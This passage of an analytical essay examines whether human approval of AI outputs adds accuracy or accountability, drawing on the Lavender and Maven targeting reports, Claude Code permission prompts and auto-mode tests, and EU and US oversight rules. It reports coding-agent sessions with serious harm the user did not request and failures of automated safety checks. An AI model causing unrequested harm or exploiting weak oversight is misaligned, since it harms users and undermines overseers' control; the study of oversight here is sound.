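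More recent evidence suggests that people often have little to add to a model's answers on difficult questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested members of the public and a small language model on questions about science, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9 per cent of questions. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78 per cent. The best rule they found, which used the confidence of both, reached 69.3 per cent. Specialists might have contributed more, but a stronger model would also have left them fewer errors to correct.

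### Judging a single decision

The human share is an average over many decisions, so it can't settle who was responsible for one bad outcome. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a separate score for how reasonable a single action was, given what the person knew. It compares the expected value U of the chosen action with that of the best one:

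reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

In the earlier combat example, a soldier who was 90 per cent sure that a target was hostile faced an expected loss of 2 from firing and 1 from waiting. Firing would score e⁻² / e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. But the units of loss were arbitrary. If every loss were ten times as large, the same decision would score e⁻²⁰ / e⁻¹⁰, or less than 0.01 per cent. An inquiry would have to agree on a scale for losses before it could interpret the score.

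*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) assigns responsibility by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different action, taking into account what each party could have known.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, the officers said that it had listed 37,000 people in Gaza as targets. One described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing except a "stamp of approval". According to an extract published in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence and normally used the 20 seconds to check that the target was male.

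The officers also said that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Ynetnews reports that this figure came from the military's own check of a random sample. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the figure.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly consistent, since in both, software gathers information before a person decides. The accounts differ mainly on how much checking followed. The IDF's description of its directives and the officers' testimony could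 both be accurate if analysts did not follow the directives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

If the officers' account is right, their check would have caught few errors. Suppose a list of 1,000 people includes 100 by mistake, 10 of them women. An officer who checks only that each target is male will reject the 10 women and approve the other 990, including 90 listed by mistake. The officer has approved 99 per cent of the list, and the error rate has fallen only from 10 to 9.1 per cent. A test that plants errors in the list could easily miss the problem if the planted errors are mostly women, because this officer would catch all of them while still approving any male civilian.

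The 10 per cent figure may not apply to the whole list either. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak say that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that anyone who scores above an adjustable threshold becomes a target. Lowering the threshold would add people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate would probably rise.

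Under Douer and Meyer's formula, an officer who approved nearly everyone on the list and nobody else would have a human share close to zero. That share covers only the officer at the screen, and the formula treats the threshold as part of the system, although a person chose it. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, legal and AI experts stress that the killing resulted from human decisions. The magazine's sources say officials also raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike.

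A proper model of the approvals would need figures that are not public:

| Missing information | Why a model needs it |
|---|---|
| How many people reviewed targets, and how many cases each one saw | To separate careful reviewers from careless ones |
| Time spent on each case, and the evidence on the screen | To establish what a reviewer could have checked |
| Rejections and the reasons for them | To separate doubts about identity from concern for civilians |
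| Independently checked error rates among approved and rejected targets | To calculate the reviewers' d' for telling correct identifications from wrong ones |
| The same reviewers' judgements without the system | To separate adoption from agreement |

### Maven

There is just as little on the public record about Maven, the targeting system that the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,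 Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that a human makes the final decision, but that he does not know whether Claude had any part in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but a reviewer could have had longer for each if many people shared the work. For example, 50 people each working a 12-hour shift could have spent an average of 36 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. The pace is a reason to ask how many people reviewed the targets, because the time available for each depends on that number.

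If outdated intelligence did cause the Minab strike, more time for review might not have helped. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the same old data that produced it will find that the two match. The reviewer then repeats the system's error, so their agreement is no evidence that the target is valid. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the recommendation with a more recent photograph or another independent source.

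### Permission to run a command

Much better figures are available for coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's undated article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

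Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests out of habit, and points out that they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas most commands are routine. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Users could therefore approve 97 per cent of commands whether they checked each one carefully or not at all.

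To find out which was more likely, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

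The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. They knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The catch rate could be higher among people protecting their own files, but it would have to be several times higher to match the automated check.

About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Users reject 3 per cent of ordinary requests, so the later group may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Fatigue could explain the difference between the groups. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking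 quickly from the start.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures don't measure the risk in an ordinary session, because the two modes may be flagged at different rates. If auto-mode sessions were flagged three times as often as manual ones, the risk per session would be slightly higher in auto mode. The planted-error test is better evidence because everyone in it faced a dangerous command. Even there, the company was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

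Approval rates also leave out the requests that users never see. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for command-line commands. Someone who chooses that option delegates future decisions and states no preference about the commands that follow. If a user approves 97 of 100 requests and a standing rule allows another 300 commands, the approval rate is 97 per cent, but the user has reviewed only a quarter of the commands.

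Since August, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, so many more commands now run without a human decision. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on. In its own test, testers did worst after a long series of requests, which is a reason to keep such reviews infrequent.

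### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors, and a log of approvals would not by itself prove compliance.

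The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Even then, Article 14 would cover few of the approvals described here, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and a general coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

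An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing". A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every decision, but European data-protection regulators do not count token approval as human involvement. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

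The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every engagement. Because it applies to weapon systems, it is less clear how far it governs software that only proposes targets to planners. The president has since ordered the department to update the directive.

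Gaube and colleagues suggest judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This standard is more demanding than any of these rules because an organisation would have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the reviewer. Planted errors provide part of that estimate. An organisation can also watch how approvals change when the AI gets worse. If the accuracy of the AI in the first example fell to 80 per cent, the careful reviewer's approval rate would fall from 94 to 82 per cent, while the inattentive reviewer's would stay the same.

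### Approval that adds little accuracy

Asking for a person's approval can establish permission as well as improve accuracy. When a coding agent is about to delete files, the user's answer determines whether it has permission. Software can't fully replace that answer, because it can only estimate what the user would want. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

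Military approval also involves more than identifying the target. The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. An officer who can't improve on a system's identification may still refuse a strike because a family is in the building. Douer and Meyer's model allows for this kind of contribution. When the system's d' is three times the person's, the human share is below 10 per cent if the person and the designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. It rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if their values differ enough that one criterion, as the model expresses it, is more than ten times the other.

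Approval can also make someone answerable for a decision. If an officer has to sign for a strike, an inquiry can ask what they knew and why they went ahead, and knowing this may make officers more careful. Gaube and colleagues include accountability and judgements about fairness and justice among the purposes of oversight. This argument holds even if the officer is no more accurate than the system.

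A signed approval may shift blame onto the person who signed it and protect everyone else. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. They argue that an operator who contributed little to an outcome may face unjustified legal liability and guilt. Gaube and colleagues describe the same problem as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

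People seem to make some allowance for this. In the quality-control experiment, students rated on a seven-point scale whether another person would remain responsible for the classification. Their average rating was 5.9 with the less accurate system and between 4.3 and 5.0 with the more accurate one. A court or military inquiry may be less forgiving, especially if the log shows only that the officer pressed "approve".

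An approval can carry legal and moral weight without improving accuracy, but holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to judge the case and the authority to say no. If an officer had 20 seconds and no duty to look at the evidence, much of the responsibility belongs to the commanders who set the pace, the threshold and the rules for checking. A log of individual approvals does not include those commanders' decisions, so an investigator would also need to see their orders.
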